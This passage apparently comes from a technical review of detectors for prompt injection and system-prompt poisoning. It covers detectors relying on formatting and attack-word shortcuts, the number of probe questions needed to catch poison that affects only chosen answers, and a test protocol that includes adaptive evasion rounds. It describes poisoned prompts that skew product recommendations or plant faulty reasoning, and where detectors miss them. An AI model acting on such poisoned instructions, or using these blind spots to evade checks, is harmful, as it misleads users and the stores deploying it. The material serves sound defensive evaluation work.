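Detectors can also score well by recognising features that happen to accompany the test attacks. Some activation probes, for example, relied on the position and formatting of injected text. In Liu's study, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on the BIPIA benchmark at a 1% false positive rate, the best result of all, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its public training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. Those inputs include none of the attack texts in Liu's BIPIA test, but the test's attack texts came from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into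 the same kinds of emails, tables and code.

Training on an attack's wording didn't help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. Its training data included 53 of 62 attacks from another collection, but as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 into product names in a shop's database, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing the 53 attacks it was trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu found no attack text from the benchmarks in its training data, but its developers had trained it on tool outputs with planted instructions.

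Formatting alone can cause false alarms. PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a tool's message that a password had been updated. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positives fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks at its default threshold.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether words common in attacks cause filters to reject harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2 rejected 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts and 53.9% of 113 harmless prompts that contained such words. The two sets also differ in other ways, so the stronger evidence is that removing the words from the 113 prompts lowered the rate to 23.8%. The same change lowered Lakera Guard's rate only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so attack words explain much of ProtectAI v2's false alarms but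 little of Lakera Guard's.

Another test put two unrelated, harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama-3 normally refused 0.5% of questions in the first position and 4% in the second. After training with StruQ, a method meant to make models resist prompt injections, it refused 6% and 90%. The model had apparently learned to treat instructions late in a prompt as attacks. The paper also reports that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics, but five of the six averages behind this claim match those of the two-question test, so question position may explain this drop too.

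Ma and colleagues' data may contain such a cue, because their ordinary examples have no user message and their examples with a conflict do. ELCD scores only the reply, but the reply's activations depend on everything before it, so the network could partly be detecting whether there was a user message. Replies that resisted a conflicting user also count as compliant, which limits this shortcut without removing it. Adding harmless user messages that agree with the system prompt would show how much the network relies on the shortcut.

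Jiang and colleagues took more care. They balanced their data so that the label couldn't be predicted from the customer's message alone. To check this, they trained a detector on only those messages, and it scored exactly 50%. They also had another model paraphrase the replies without giveaway phrases such as "given your". This lowered the AUROC for exploitation by only 3.2 percentage points, so those phrases weren't the main signal.

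A careless test can give a comparison detector a cue unrelated to poisoning, even though the detector doesn't look for suspicious words. If every poisoned system prompt in the test is the trusted prompt plus a paragraph, the added length alone may change the answers. The detector would then seem to detect poisoning when it was only responding to longer prompts.

### How many questions to ask

A poisoned prompt that affects every answer can show up on the first question. One that affects only chosen questions stays hidden until somebody asks one of them. If it affects a share *r* of questions, and a defender draws *n* probe questions at random, the chance that at least one is affected is

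1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of questions affected | Chance that 50 probes include one | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

A test can include an affected question and still miss the poison. If 1% of questions are affected and the comparison raises an alarm on only 60% of those, each probe has a 0.6% chance of detecting the poison, and a 95% chance of detecting it at least once takes 498 probes.

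False alarms also accumulate across questions, as they do when a store tests one session repeatedly. To keep the overall rate at 1% over 299 questions, the store must lower the rate for each question to about 0.0033%. Twenty replies from each prompt are still enough to detect a strong effect at that rate. If the trusted prompt produces "Alder" all 20 times, Fisher's test would raise an alarm when the suspect prompt produces it 7 times or fewer. The test would catch a reversed recommendation but usually miss a fall from 100% to 50%.

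Asking 299 questions with 20 replies from each prompt would cost about $420. The store can save most of that by first getting one reply per question from each prompt, for about $21 in total, and following up only the questions on which the two replies disagree. If it gets 20 new replies from each prompt for those questions, it needs to correct only for the number of questions it follows up. However, the first pass will often miss an answer that the poison changes only half the time. The store has to run this test only once for each version of its system prompt, not for every session.

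Asking questions that an attacker is likely to target helps more than adding random ones. An attacker who poisons a shop's prompt probably wants to influence which product the assistant recommends, what it says about refunds or which links it gives. If the poison affects 1% of all questions but 20% of those that ask for a recommendation, a tester needs 14 recommendation questions, instead of 299 random ones, for a 95% chance of asking at least one affected question.

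The store may guess the attacker's target wrong, so it should keep some random questions. With 25 questions about recommendations and 25 random ones, the chance of asking at least one affected question is 99.7% if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong and none of the 25 recommendation questions is affected, the chance is 22%, compared with 39% for 50 random questions.

The defender doesn't need to know the exact wording of the target question. Pham and Le tested their prompts on new paraphrases of the question, and the attack still worked on many of them. Attackers need the attack to work on paraphrases because users phrase things in their own way, but this also gives a defender's probe on the right subject a good chance of triggering it.

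Sometimes a test question on the right subject still misses the attack. One of the poisoned prompts in *System Prompt Poisoning* contains a worked example that compares 9.7 with 9.8 by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. This gives the right answer, because 8 is more than 7, but the same method makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. A defender who tested only pairs of decimals of equal length would find nothing wrong. In a poisoned chat template, the condition that triggers the attack is a phrase, which can appear in a question on any subject. The best test questions are then real customer messages, copied word for word, because the attacker chose a phrase that customers are likely to use.

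### A test protocol

A fair test has to vary where the poison is, how many answers it affects and which reference the detector uses. The poison can be in the system prompt, the history or a tool output, and it can affect every answer or only the answers to chosen questions. That makes six kinds of poisoned session, plus a clean kind with no poison.

The detector should compare each session with two references. One keeps the session's own system prompt and leaves out the text from untrusted sources. The other uses a trusted copy of the system prompt and keeps everything else. The table gives the expected results if the effects simply cancel. "Missed" means the detector flags these sessions no more often than clean ones.

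| Poison in | Affects | Same system prompt, untrusted text removed | Trusted system prompt, same history |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Every answer | Missed | Caught |
| System prompt | Chosen questions | Missed | Caught if the question is affected |
| History or tool output | Every answer | Caught | Missed |
| History or tool output | Chosen questions | Caught if the question is affected | Missed |
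| Nowhere | Nothing | False alarms only | False alarms only |

These are predictions, and the cells marked "missed" help check the test itself. If a detector catches 60% of poisoned system prompts even though both contexts contain the same poisoned prompt, then either the prompt changes how the assistant treats the text that the reference leaves out, or the detector has found a cue that the designers overlooked.

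The history and tool outputs share two rows here but need separate tests. A forged assistant turn looks like the assistant's own work, so a defender who removes only outside documents will leave it in the reference. A few sessions should also have poison in both the system prompt and a review, because poison in one can hide poison in the other. Those sessions need a third reference that changes both.

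The clean sessions have to include harmless changes to the system prompt. The store might extend its returns period from 30 to 60 days, ask for shorter answers or add a range of tents. These edits should match the poisoned ones in length and position, so that a detector can't use either to identify the poison. Without harmless edits, the threshold for the trusted reference would be far too low, because even one bland sentence in the prompt can make a comparison flag a difference, as Chen and colleagues showed in their audit.

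If a store's prompt never changed for good reasons, a checksum would be enough to detect tampering. Comparing behaviour is useful when the prompt changes often and the store wants to know whether an update did more than it should. For example, a new returns period doesn't affect which boots are waterproof, so after that update the store can leave questions about returns out of the comparison and treat any change in the recommendations as suspicious.

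Developers should also hold back some attacks and topics for the test. A comparison detector needs no attacks for training, but its developers can still tailor it to the attacks they know. They might choose their probes and distance measure using direct instructions and false examples about boots, then test the detector on faulty reasoning and false claims about tents. Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar cases. When Jiang and colleagues left one kind of customer trouble out of the training data, their detectors spotted its exploitation with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same number of replies covering every kind.

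The sessions should vary in length too. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks hidden in long documents such as research papers and email threads. Meta SecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injections, had attack success rates close to zero on earlier benchmarks with short inputs, but when it reviewed long synthetic papers, one simple attack succeeded every time. This tested a defence rather than a detector, but it is a good reason not to assume that a detector's results on three-turn sessions will hold after 50 turns.

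A reasonable test would use 100 sessions for each of the six kinds of poisoning, 1,000 clean sessions to set the thresholds and another 1,000 to check them. Half the sessions in each clean set should have a harmless change to the prompt. With 100 sessions, a detection rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points, so smaller differences between detectors could be due to chance. If ten of the 1,000 checking sessions raise an alarm, the true false-positive rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. In the rows for chosen questions, the test should always ask an affected question, because the formula for random probes already gives the chance of finding one.

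With one question per session and 20 replies from each of the three contexts, the 2,600 sessions would cost about $5,500. The results should give the detection rate at 1% false positives for each cell separately, because a detector that catches every attack in one cell and none in another would average 50%. They should also give separate false-positive rates for changed and unchanged prompts.

These attacks are all fixed in advance. Liu treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds because an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it. In a final round, someone who knows the method should therefore get a set number of attempts to evade the detector. Testers should keep those results separate in the store and withhold some of its probe questions from that person.
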